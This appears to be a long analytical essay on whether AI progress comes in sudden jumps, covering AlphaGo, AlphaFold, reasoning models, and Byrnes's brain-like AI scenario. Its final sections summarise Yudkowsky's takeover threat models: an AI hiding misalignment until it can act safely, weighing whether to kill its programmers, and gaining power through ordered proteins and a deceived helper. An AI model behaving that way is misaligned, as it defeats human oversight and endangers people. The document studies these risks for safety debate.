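AI Impacts does not seem to have scored Go as a discontinuity. Its list of research projects, quoted in Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, includes Go programs, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to check, but none of the 21 case studies in its survey is about Go. No single row of the table reaches the survey's ten-year minimum for a discontinuity. But together, the four versions gained 3,256 points in about two years. That gain would have taken 16 years at the old rate, so the series finished about 14 years ahead of the earlier trend.

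Christiano started from the best program of 2012 and calculated that AlphaGo's jump equaled 11 years of progress at the previous rate. He lowered this to about ten after allowing for faster hardware and for the way games between similar programs exaggerate rating differences. His estimate at the start of the discussion had been five. So AlphaGo was probably a moderate discontinuity, well short of the hundred years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a large one.

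Christiano had first measured progress in stones, the head start a stronger player gives a weaker one. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had searched for a measure that made the past look predictable. Christiano answered that the graph dated from 2014 and that each of his stones was a fixed number of Elo points. At least one forecast was also close. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was a year too early. However, progress then slowed, and he might have predicted a later date if he had extended the trend again in 2015. AlphaGo reached the top human level slightly early, but how far it went beyond that level was much more surprising.

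Part of the first jump came from hardware. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* notes that deep learning was already improving Go programs before AlphaGo, and that AlphaGo's own rating varied greatly with the machines it ran on. In DeepMind's 2016 paper, AlphaGo was rated 2,181 with one graphics chip, 2,890 with eight, and 3,140 when spread over 176. With one chip, it was about 250 points ahead of Crazy Stone, or a little over a year of progress. But the hardware used during play doesn't explain the later versions' gains. AlphaGo Zero played on four TPUs and beat a version that used 48, and by then the extra computing power was going into training.

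### How long AI took to pass human players

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first beginner-level chess program to 1957 and the first program rated higher than any human to 2006, 49 years later. The gap is 40 years if the endpoint is instead Deep Blue's match victory over the world champion in 1997.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) found that Go programs had passed beginners by 1987 and the best players by 2017. Crossing that range took at least 30 years. It may have taken longer, because nobody knows how well the first program, written in 1968, played. If it was already as good as a beginner, Go also took 49 years.

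Programs went from strong play to beating top human players faster in Go than in chess. In 1983 Belle became the first chess program to earn a US master's rating, and Deep Blue's victory came 14 years later. The best Go programs of 2012 played like strong amateurs, and AlphaGo beat Lee four years later. The two starting points aren't exactly equivalent, but the shorter time in Go fits Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a task to surpassing everyone at it. Christiano also expected this progress to take years rather than decades in most fields, as it since has in mathematics contests, so the shorter time in Go doesn't clearly favor either of them.

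Within a single training run, however, AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play in a day and a half. Developers who tested a new system only before and after such a run would never see it at human level. This run was unsurprising because earlier AlphaGo versions were already superhuman, so its developers knew roughly what to expect.

### A small field and a large budget

Christiano's explanation for AlphaGo is that a large laboratory had entered a field of individual programmers. One programmer did most of the work on Zen, one of the best earlier Go programs. DeepMind could therefore make many easy improvements that a heavily funded field would already have made.

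Suppose a program gains a fixed number of points each time the total effort put into the problem doubles. If a field has accumulated 30 units of effort and a laboratory adds 300, the total rises 11-fold, or about 3.5 doublings. If the field has accumulated 3,000 units, the same 300 raises the total by only 10%, or about 0.14 of a doubling. The same effort therefore produces about 25 times as much progress in the first field as in the second.

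Chess is an unusually good test because DeepMind applied almost the same method to it at almost the same time. Programmers had spent decades improving chess programs, with far more effort than had gone into Go. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. The ratings that AI Impacts cites rose from 2,902 in 2006 to 3,558 in 2020, or about 47 points a year, so AlphaZero's lead equaled roughly one year of progress, compared with more than ten years for DeepMind's lead in Go.

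The comparison is imperfect because the best chess programs draw most of their games, which makes it hard for any of them to gain a large rating lead. Yudkowsky also noted that DeepMind was aiming for a simpler and more general program rather than the strongest possible one, since chess no longer seemed an interesting problem. He still expected the chess trend to bend upward when the AlphaZero family arrived, but it apparently didn't bend much. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* singles out only one jump, worth four years of progress, which came in 2008, long before AlphaZero.

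Yudkowsky's point that total spending matters less than where the money goes applies to Go too. Companies were spending billions on better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of about 15 people with access to a large company's chips was trying to build a similar system.

This is a good objection to treating total AI spending as a guarantee of smooth progress. It explains Go less convincingly, because people who followed computer Go could have seen that few programmers were working on it and none had much money. Using Christiano's explanation, they could have said in advance that Go was more likely to jump than chess. Yudkowsky's explanation doesn't identify which neglected design will succeed, and he said he could not have named Go in 2015. A better test of his view is a jump in a field that many experts were already working on.

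### Protein structure and the CASP contest

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, so biologists have long tried to predict it from the amino acid sequence.

Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested predictions of protein shapes every two years. The organizers give each team the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published. Nobody can look up the answers, which makes CASP a better test than most AI benchmarks.

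Its main score is the GDT, or global distance test. The judges lay the predicted shape over the real one and count how many amino acids are close to their true positions:

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈)/4

Here *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström, *P*₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, a little less than the width of an atom. If 60% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and 100% within 8, the score is about 84. CASP's founder, John Moult, has said informally that a score around 90 is comparable to the results of experiments.

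The hardest proteins in the contest are those that don't resemble any known structure. Between 2006 and 2016, the best team's median score on these was around 40 or lower. DeepMind first entered in 2018, at CASP13, and the original AlphaFold scored a little under 60. According to DeepMind's 2020 paper, AlphaFold produced accurate structures for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, compared with 14 for the next best method. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall.

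The original AlphaFold predicted distances between pairs of amino acids, and a separate procedure then looked for a shape that fit them. AlphaFold 2 predicted the positions of the atoms directly. It compared the protein with related ones from other species, because amino acids that touch each other tend to change together during evolution. It then refined its prediction several times. According to DeepMind's 2021 paper, AlphaFold 2's typical error in the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

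Whether this was a discontinuity depends heavily on which earlier trend we assume. If we generously assume that scores had been rising by one point a year, the 2018 result was about 17 years early and the 2020 result another 26. If we treat the decade before 2016 as completely flat, any improvement counts as an infinite jump, and the measure is useless. If we extend the faster pace set between 2016 and 2018, AlphaFold 2 was only about one year early. The judges also use new proteins each time, and some sets are harder than others. The two results together were probably a moderate discontinuity, and a clearer one than AlphaGo. But anyone who had treated the first AlphaFold as the start of a new trend should have been much less surprised by the second.

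From AlphaFold to AlphaFold 2, usefulness may have jumped more sharply than the score. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape, while the original was not. The original is a real example of a precursor that had much of its successor's technology but little of its practical effect.

AlphaFold 2 is also harder for Christiano's view to explain than Go. About a hundred groups entered CASP14, and some of their leaders had worked on the problem for decades. Computing power alone doesn't explain DeepMind's victory either. DeepMind trained the final system within a few weeks on 128 TPU cores, roughly equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics chips, although the experiments that led to the design must have used much more. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind's advantage was that only it knew how to combine so many ideas into such a complicated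 system without an example to follow.

However, most of the hundred groups were small academic teams, and none had DeepMind's combination of full-time engineers, AI researchers and biologists. Christiano's explanation can therefore be extended to AlphaFold if it refers to the size of the biggest existing project rather than the number of people working on the problem. That version is less reassuring about AI, because a well-funded industry might still have no large project on some important approach.

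### How soon others caught up, and what changed

Rivals soon learned from both versions of AlphaFold. By early 2020, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had a method that did better than the first AlphaFold on the 2018 targets. In July 2021, less than eight months after CASP14, the same laboratory published RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's method and code on the same day. OpenFold, an academic project, later retrained AlphaFold 2 from scratch and matched the original's accuracy. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without releasing the code, other groups had similar systems within about six months.

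Go followed much the same pattern. Karlsson describes how human players began to get more skilled and creative about 18 months after AlphaGo, around the time the open-source program Leela Zero appeared. Players seem to have learned much more from a program they could study at home than from watching DeepMind's matches.

In 2021 Christiano said he didn't know what AlphaFold 2 was good for, and guessed that its value was fairly small. That was too pessimistic, at least for biologists. By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as experimenters had found. Two of AlphaFold 2's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker. In November 2025 Google DeepMind reported that more than three million researchers had used AlphaFold. It also cited an Innovation Growth Lab analysis,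 which found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. AlphaFold 2 may have caused only part of that difference, because more productive laboratories may have been more likely to adopt it.

Medicine has changed more slowly. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of DeepMind, had hoped to begin its first clinical trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 Hassabis moved the target to the end of 2026. Even a perfect prediction of a protein's shape removes only one step in making a drug. If that step takes six months of a 12-year project, removing it saves about 4% of the time, and the company still has to show that the drug is safe and works. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about vaccine design. Because the other steps remained, a large jump in one scientific ability left the economy largely unchanged.

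### From one task to many

In response to the argument from AlphaGo Zero, Hanson said that one simple tool's success at one task is weak evidence about how complicated a broadly capable system has to be. AlphaZero weakens this objection slightly, since the same method mastered three games. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and all three games have exact rules, a clear winner and no hidden information. AlphaFold 2 was also limited to one domain, predicting protein structures. Neither jump widened the range of tasks a single system could do, which a generality threshold would require.

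AlphaGo Zero is more relevant to self-improvement. Each round of training made the program better at producing the games it would learn from next, and it surpassed every human player this way without any help. Christiano agreed that AI would improve AI extremely fast if the process were like AlphaZero, but he didn't think it would be like that. A Go program can play millions of games quickly and learn exactly who won each one. An AI researcher may have to wait weeks for a large experiment to finish, and often can't tell whether a promising result will hold up at a larger scale. AI research therefore resembles Go most closely in small programming and optimization tasks that a computer can score within minutes. AlphaGo Zero is a fairly good precedent for a sudden takeoff if these tasks turn out to be most of the work, but a poor one if progress depends mainly on large experiments and judgment.

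Even the AlphaGo series took two years to go from beating Fan Hui to its final strength. Ajeya Cotra pointed out during the 2021 debate that Yudkowsky had said AI might go from below human level to far above it in two hours if it were improving itself, but might take a couple of years if the process were more like scaling up AlphaGo. Christiano also expected it to take roughly a couple of years. If so, much of their disagreement is about how much change weaker AI will have brought to the world before those two years begin.

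DeepMind's leads were also harmless in a way that a lead in general AI might not be. A laboratory can't use skill at Go or protein structure prediction to stop its rivals from catching up, and DeepMind's rivals largely caught up within a year or two. A similar lead in hacking, persuasion or AI research could be much more dangerous, because its owner, or the AI itself, might be able to use it before anyone else had a comparable system.

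## A jump caused by a new kind of AI

A *paradigm* is a basic way of building AI, such as training large neural networks to predict text. Scaling laws and time horizons describe systems from roughly one paradigm. A system from a different paradigm could start below the current trend line and rise more steeply, so someone can accept every smooth curve since 2018 and still expect a jump.

Soares argued this in 2018, in remarks that appear in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*. He expected different groups to build AI in different ways, and some of their systems to improve extremely quickly just after they began to work. He thought a new system might sometimes surpass all of human knowledge in an afternoon. He didn't think the main issue was whether a single AI would leap forward while it was learning. Google's search engine, he said, had improved very steeply between not working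 and working a little. To make AlphaZero, DeepMind had redesigned the program that beat Lee Sedol rather than just training it further, and the new program improved more steeply as it learned.

Grace replied that by "discontinuity" she already meant one system doing much better than the one before it. If so, AI Impacts' survey is relevant to Soares's argument, because it tracked the best result at each date, whichever technology achieved it. Its trends therefore include changes of paradigm, such as the one from ocean liners to airplanes. Large jumps were still rare, although airplanes caused one.

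### Prototypes, secrets and forecasts from biology

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky argued for expecting the decisive system to be a research prototype, because turning an invention into a product takes so long that prototypes will be far more advanced than anything on sale. If the method is also a "secret" in Thiel's sense, a trend fitted to products will miss the decisive system.

He made a similar objection to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a human-level AI, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, she gave "transformative AI" a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

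Yudkowsky answered in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that this kind of forecast had failed before. His first example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. Earlier forecasters based their estimates on the computation of a single brain, and Yudkowsky said Cotra's approach called for about ten trillion times as much. Estimates that vary this widely put no useful limit on what an unknown method would need.

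Yudkowsky turned out to be right about the date, but AI has progressed faster than Cotra predicted within the paradigm she had in mind, not through a new one. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges that most of her disputed assumptions held up, including her emphasis on scale, but that a forecast centered on the 2050s is no longer plausible.

### How much computing power is waiting

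A new method usually starts on small machines. If it works, its developers can move it to the chips that companies bought for the old method.

The size of the resulting jump depends on how much unused computing power is available. Suppose a new method draws level with the best existing AI on a fraction of the largest cluster, and each further tenfold increase in computing power helps it as much as it helped the old method. By the rough figures given earlier, effective computing power has been growing about 9.4-fold a year. Scaling the new method up by a factor *F* is then worth

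log *F* / log 9.4

years of progress at the earlier rate.

| Share of the largest cluster in use when the new method draws level | Possible scale-up | Years of progress gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2-fold | 0.3 |
| 1/10 | 10-fold | 1.0 |
| 1/100 | 100-fold | 2.1 |
| 1/10,000 | 10,000-fold | 4.1 |

If the chips are available, this progress takes only as long as a training run, perhaps a few months. If the new method also gains twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute, as a steeper curve implies, the figures in the last column double. But if companies notice the method early and are already using half of their largest cluster for it by the time it matches the old one, there is little left to gain from giving it more chips.

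### Byrnes's brain-like AI

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the most detailed recent scenario of this kind. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how the brain works, doesn't believe language models will ever become superhuman across the board, but he expects somebody to find a brain-like learning algorithm that will.

His main evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a roughly uniform learning system made of 100 million repeating units, with a design simple enough for our genes to specify. That one design handles domains our ancestors never encountered, a point Yudkowsky also makes in his argument from evolution. Nobody knows how it works, despite decades of research, so there must be at least one very powerful learning algorithm that AI developers haven't found. This is a good argument that such an algorithm exists, but a weaker argument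 that it would need little computing power or could be perfected quickly.

Byrnes guesses that training it would take a thousandth of the computation that developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, could do that in 23 days at full speed. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is 200,000 times the computing power of ten H100s, an increase worth 5.4 years of progress by the formula above. This is less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity, but only because AI has been improving so quickly.

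He also expects the design to need very little research to get from its first impressive result to superintelligence, perhaps zero to 30 person-years over no more than about two calendar years. By contrast, in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, it takes millions of person-years of research to get between the same two points. Byrnes doesn't rule out that a single training run could pass both.

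His reason is that language models owe most of their ability to imitating human writing. This makes them useful early, but it is unclear how they can go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, so most of the difficulty would come before it could do anything impressive. Once it could reach human-level understanding, more training time and a little more research would take it further. Its developers would have little reason to sell an early version, because they wouldn't need the money for chips and could improve it faster than they could bring it to market. Superintelligence could then arrive in a world much like today's, even without AI-run research.

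Byrnes also asks gradualists to identify the obstacle that would slow this down. He can't think of one that would allow the new AI to do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work.

### Whether worse versions come first

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, suggested an obstacle to such a jump. The first brain-like AI would probably need far more computing power than a brain to match the best human experts, and making the algorithm efficient would take years. Somebody with a huge cluster would train a cruder version that could do much of the work of AI research long before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Developers could also get useful results earlier by combining the new method with language models or letting it imitate human writing. He thought that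 much of what makes language models work would fit into a guide of about 30 pages, but they had taken many years to develop.

Greenblatt used AlphaGo Zero to estimate how much more computation it takes to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play, an improvement of about 5.5 standard deviations among human players. In Go, each tenfold increase in computation added two to four standard deviations, so the full improvement took roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation. Once AI matches the best people in other work, he expects a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same improvement would take almost 40,000 times as much computation, or nearly five years of growth if effective computing power grows 9.4-fold a year. But if the new method had matched the best people using only ten chips, the hardware needed for that increase would already exist. Greenblatt's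 estimate therefore supports a slow transition only if he is also right that the method will first succeed at a large scale.

Christiano replied more generally that most new technologies start out worse than what they replace. In a small field, he said, people may ignore a new technology until it takes the lead, but in a large field they usually invest heavily well before then. An observer would therefore see the continuous performance curves of the old and new technologies approach each other and could estimate when they would cross. He thought AI might well look fairly different in 20 years, but probably not within five. He allowed for surprises from private projects that put in, for example, 20 person-years of effort before announcing anything.

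Given that allowance, the disagreement is about how much work the new kind of AI would take to develop. If Byrnes is right that 30 person-years might be enough, an entire takeoff could happen within a private project barely larger than the ones Christiano had in mind. If it takes thousands, as language models did, other people will almost certainly find out about the work.

Rivals would also try to copy a successful method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts that the computation needed to match an existing model will fall about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. At 20-fold, a company with half the leader's computing power would catch up in about three months. But these figures describe a field in which companies publish many of their methods and can learn from one another's products. A secret prototype would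 give rivals much less to work from. Copying is also less reassuring in Byrnes's scenario, where tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once they knew how.

Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with little hardware will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He gives roughly a 10% chance to a jump worth at least two years of AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and 20% to one at some point before AI becomes vastly superhuman. He thinks people who work on AI safety somewhat underrate such jumps.

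### Reasoning models as a test case

The closest thing to a paradigm change since these debates began came in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows what happened to progress across many tests. No single test works for both weak and strong models, because the weak ones fail everything on a hard test and the strong ones pass everything on an easy one. Epoch AI therefore estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model at the same time, using the formula

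expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the test separates models. If *a* is 0.2, a model five points above the test's difficulty should score 73%, and a model five points below it should score 27%. Models that take both an old test and a new one link the two, which puts everything on one scale. As with Elo ratings, a straight line on this scale means that the odds of success multiply by the same factor each year. With *a* at 0.2, a gain of 8 points multiplies them by 5, and a gain of 14 points by 16.

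Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 afterward, roughly 90% faster. It warned that estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found a steady rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models. So progress sped up once and then stayed at the new rate.

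Epoch AI's date of April 2024 doesn't quite fit reasoning models as the cause, because it is five months before o1-preview. Either Epoch AI's method can't date the change that precisely or something else started it. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up in October 2024, which fits reasoning models better.

A jump caused by a new kind of AI should be visible in its first scores. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and adding 8 points a year gives about 140 for December 2024. The full version of o1, released that month, scored 142.7, with a 90% interval that starts at 140.9. That is about three points above the earlier trend, or four months ahead of it. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times as much computation in the main stage of training. At a growth rate of 9.4-fold a year, that is about one year of progress.

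The steeper slope mattered more. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 167, about 13 points above an extension of the old line, or 20 months ahead of it. Epoch AI also fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress. On three, including the ECI, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

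Developers achieved some of this speed by quickly giving reinforcement learning a larger share of the chips they already had. *METR Time Horizons* expected this boost to fade in 2026 or 2027, but the ECI had shown no slowdown by September 2026.

Soares was therefore right that a new kind of system can improve along a steeper curve, and anyone who had extended the line from early 2024 would have badly underestimated the AI of 2026. But the first reasoning models were only modestly better than their predecessors. In January 2025, four months after o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on math and programming tests. Reasoning models were also a fairly small change, since developers built them from the same text-predicting networks as before. They are therefore better evidence of how an addition to the current method behaves than of how a replacement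 would.

### How few innovations mattered

Gradualists also reply that a long trend already averages over many innovations. One participant in these discussions recalled the chip designer Jim Keller describing the steady improvement of computer chips as a series of S-curves, in which each new technique worked for a while and then gave way to another. If AI progress is like this, the next big idea should help continue the trend rather than break it.

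In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how many ideas have mattered. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations, and found that most saved less than half of the computation. Together, the innovations they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times they would have predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

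Much of the missing progress came from the Transformer, the design that replaced the older LSTM network after 2017. Its advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold reduction in the computation needed from the switch to an early Transformer. Dividing computation better between larger models and more text gives a further 3.7-fold reduction, and everything else gives another 2.6-fold reduction.

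| Source of efficiency by 2023 | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6 | 12% |

The factor of 352 is uncertain because the researchers trained no model larger than 29 million parameters, and 2023 budgets were more than a million times the smallest in their fit. When they made the difference between the two designs' scaling 25% larger or smaller, the first two rows still accounted for most of the gain. They didn't test improvements in training data, and their estimate excludes reasoning models.

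If the estimate is roughly right, the trend in efficiency mostly reflects two ideas, so its average is a poor basis for predicting the effect of a third. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reaches a similar but milder conclusion, that such findings are weak evidence against predicting future progress in methods from past progress.

However, the Transformer did not cause a sudden jump in what AI could do. Training budgets were small when it appeared, so its advantage was modest at first and grew as companies spent more. If they had instead spent those years building ever larger LSTMs, and somebody had invented the Transformer only in 2023, the 352-fold gain estimated above would have been available all at once. That is about 2.6 years of progress at 9.4-fold a year. The next such idea will arrive when enormous clusters already exist, so the Transformer's smooth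 arrival is weaker evidence about its successor than it seems.

Byrnes uses the same findings to defend his scenario. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he argues that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer, have improved efficiency perhaps tenfold since 2018. He takes this as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the best version of a method, so a new paradigm wouldn't need a long period of tuning. As a check, he considers nanochat, a program that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He guesses that this 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold), more efficient use of the hardware (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold).

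Even on these figures, factors other than hardware together produced a hundredfold improvement over seven years, after the basic method was known. Byrnes answers that a brain-like AI would not depend on training data in the same way. Excluding data leaves an improvement of about 12-fold, which developers could achieve faster if each experiment were cheap. He acknowledges that he has no experience training language models and that the analogy is not very strong evidence.

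Other findings about scale make it less likely that a small group with few chips will make the breakthrough. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, about a tenth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, but Epoch AI notes that the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a method may look unremarkable, or even worse than the old one, until somebody tries it on a large cluster. If the next paradigm is like this, the companies with the most chips are most likely to discover it, and they will probably already be using a large share of those chips when they do.

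### What current AI can't settle

No result from language models can show how a completely different design would behave. Byrnes's claim is conditional: if brain-like AI arrives, the takeoff will be sudden. What language models can do is make that condition less likely to matter. Greenblatt put the chance that AGI would come basically from scaling up language models at about 65%, assuming it arrives before 2035. Someone who agrees, and who thinks another paradigm would have a one-in-three chance of causing a hard takeoff, should put the chance of one happening this way at about

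0.35 × 1/3 ≈ 12%

Byrnes would put both numbers much higher, but one of his predictions about language models already looks doubtful. He expected them to remain a routine aid to researchers, like a search engine or a programming tool. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that they have become considerably more than that, though they don't yet do research on their own. He also predicted that language models would never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If they do, his reason for expecting a different paradigm will be much weaker.

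Language models might also discover the next paradigm themselves. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely and says he isn't sure it would matter, because the new AI would be just as dangerous. It does matter to the dispute about takeoff, because models capable of this would probably have changed the world a great deal already. The new paradigm might still cause a jump, but people would have had years of warnings before it.

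Christiano's complaint about claiming credit for surprises applies here too. Anyone who expects a jump from an unknown paradigm can't count a surprising new language model as evidence for their view. They have to base their probability on the history of technology and on what they know about brains, and they can't get a date from either. Byrnes guesses that the new paradigm is 5 to 25 years away, so two decades of smooth progress could still be consistent with his view.

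Researchers could still look for early signs. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage widened from 7.9-fold to 29-fold in models small enough to train cheaply. A laboratory could compare other new designs with the Transformer at several small sizes and watch for one that gains on it as the models get larger. This would work for a method that is already useful in small models, but it would miss one that does almost nothing until its last piece is in place, which is the kind Byrnes expects.

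## The 2022 list of lethalities and alignment failing all at once

A jump in AI's abilities would be much less dangerous if alignment kept up with it. In his June 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argued that alignment would not keep up. Soares condensed the main argument and called it the "sharp left turn".

Yudkowsky's standard for success was low. He said he would accept an AGI that could carry out some enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought alignment was possible. He guessed that researchers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he worried that they would have to discover the textbook's methods themselves, when one mistake could be fatal.

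Many of his points would apply even if takeoff lasted decades. For example, he argued that people who rate an AI's answers make systematic errors, which the AI will learn, and that nobody can tell from a network's parameters what it is planning. Nine items are more directly relevant to a jump. MIRI's later edition cuts some asides and changes a few terms, but makes these nine claims in almost the same words.

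| Item | Claim | Does it need a sudden jump? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human ability is not a ceiling for AI | No |
| 2 | A sufficiently capable AI can easily gain overwhelming power | No, but the AI must be far ahead of everyone's defenses |
| 3 | Alignment has to work on the first dangerous try | No, but a jump makes failure more likely |
| 12 | More intelligent systems face new situations and options | No, but a larger step brings more of them |
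| 13 | Many problems don't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous | No |
| 14 | Some problems appear only when AI could actually defeat people | No |
| 15 | Many safeguards fail at about the same time | Yes |
| 21, 22 | Abilities generalize further than alignment | No, but a jump would leave little time to notice |

Gradualists can accept the first claim, which Yudkowsky illustrated with AlphaZero, a system that surpassed human players without learning from their games. He added that the theoretical limit on how much can be learned from evidence is very high. One bit of information can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by their probability, so 30 bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from a billion equally likely ones.

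To illustrate the second, he imagined an AI that orders proteins over the internet, persuades an unsuspecting person to mix them, and thereby obtains microscopic machinery that can build whatever it designs. This scenario requires a very capable AI, but the AI need not have arrived suddenly. Christiano replied later that month, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, that by the time such an AI existed, weaker AIs would have greatly advanced research or taken over in more ordinary ways. The AI Yudkowsky imagined could therefore appear at the end of a gradual takeoff, but it would face a very different world from today's.

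### One critical try

According to Yudkowsky, most of the danger comes from having to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but they can't learn from a mistake that lets an AI kill everyone. The first AI able to do this might be one that a company has authorized to build nanotechnology, or one that hacks into enough computers to build something smarter than itself.

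A gradual takeoff also has a first dangerous system, but it will be more like the systems that people have already tested. Suppose 20 equal steps in ability separate the strongest system that is safe to test from the first that is dangerous, and each step has a 10% chance of breaking the AI's alignment. If developers leap over all 20 at once, the chance that alignment survives is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If they stop after each step and repair whatever broke, only the last step is untested, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90%. That still leaves a 10% chance of one, so someone can expect a gradual takeoff and also consider AI extremely dangerous, as Christiano did.

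The calculation assumes that developers notice each failure. If the AI hides its failures until it can act safely, as in the earlier concealment example, nobody repairs them and the chance falls back to 12%, however small the steps are.

Christiano agreed that there would be a first critical try, but he thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that people can't learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can produce small-scale examples of deception, for instance, and see which remedies work. Christiano thought the greater difficulty was institutional, because nothing forces a company to solve the problem before it builds a stronger system.

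### Problems that appear late

Yudkowsky had two reasons to doubt that experiments on weaker systems would be enough. A more intelligent AI has more options, so a method that worked when the AI had few options may fail when it has many. A problem that developers have fixed may also come back in a stronger system.

His main example of a problem was an AI that changes its behavior to look more aligned than it is. He expected superintelligent AI to have this problem but didn't claim to know how early it would appear. If it appears midway through the sequence of problems, about half of them will come after it, but he made clear that this was only a guess from ignorance. If this kind of deception is equally likely to appear at any point in the sequence, the share of problems that come after it could easily be as low as 5% or as high as 95%. Problems that appear after deception may still appear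 before AI is able to kill anyone.

Developers can try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky argued that for this to succeed, they would have to predict all the dangerous problems, reproduce them realistically enough, and find solutions that still work in much stronger systems. He doubted they would manage all of this.

The choice of whether to kill and replace its programmers seems especially hard to reproduce in a weaker AI, because an AI can't seriously consider it until it has a good chance of succeeding. Developers can simulate the choice and train the weaker AI to choose well, but Yudkowsky expected such training to produce disconnected patches that would break in a superintelligence. The developers would also face a situation none of them had experienced. These problems don't depend on a sudden jump in capability, because even an AI that improves slowly will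 at some point have this option for the first time.

The claim that many safeguards fail together depends on a sudden jump in capability. One safeguard may rely on people being able to check the AI's work, and another on the AI being unable to tell a test from real use. In a gradual takeoff, the second might fail two years before the first, which would give developers time to replace it. After a large enough jump, both could fail in the same week.

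Yudkowsky's evidence for this comes from human history. He describes a human takeoff that lasted about 50,000 years. In his account, people still broadly served evolution's "goal" of reproduction when farming began, about 40,000 years in. Then they developed a great deal of technology in one fast burst, including contraception. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, less than three generations ago, so natural selection has had almost no time to respond.

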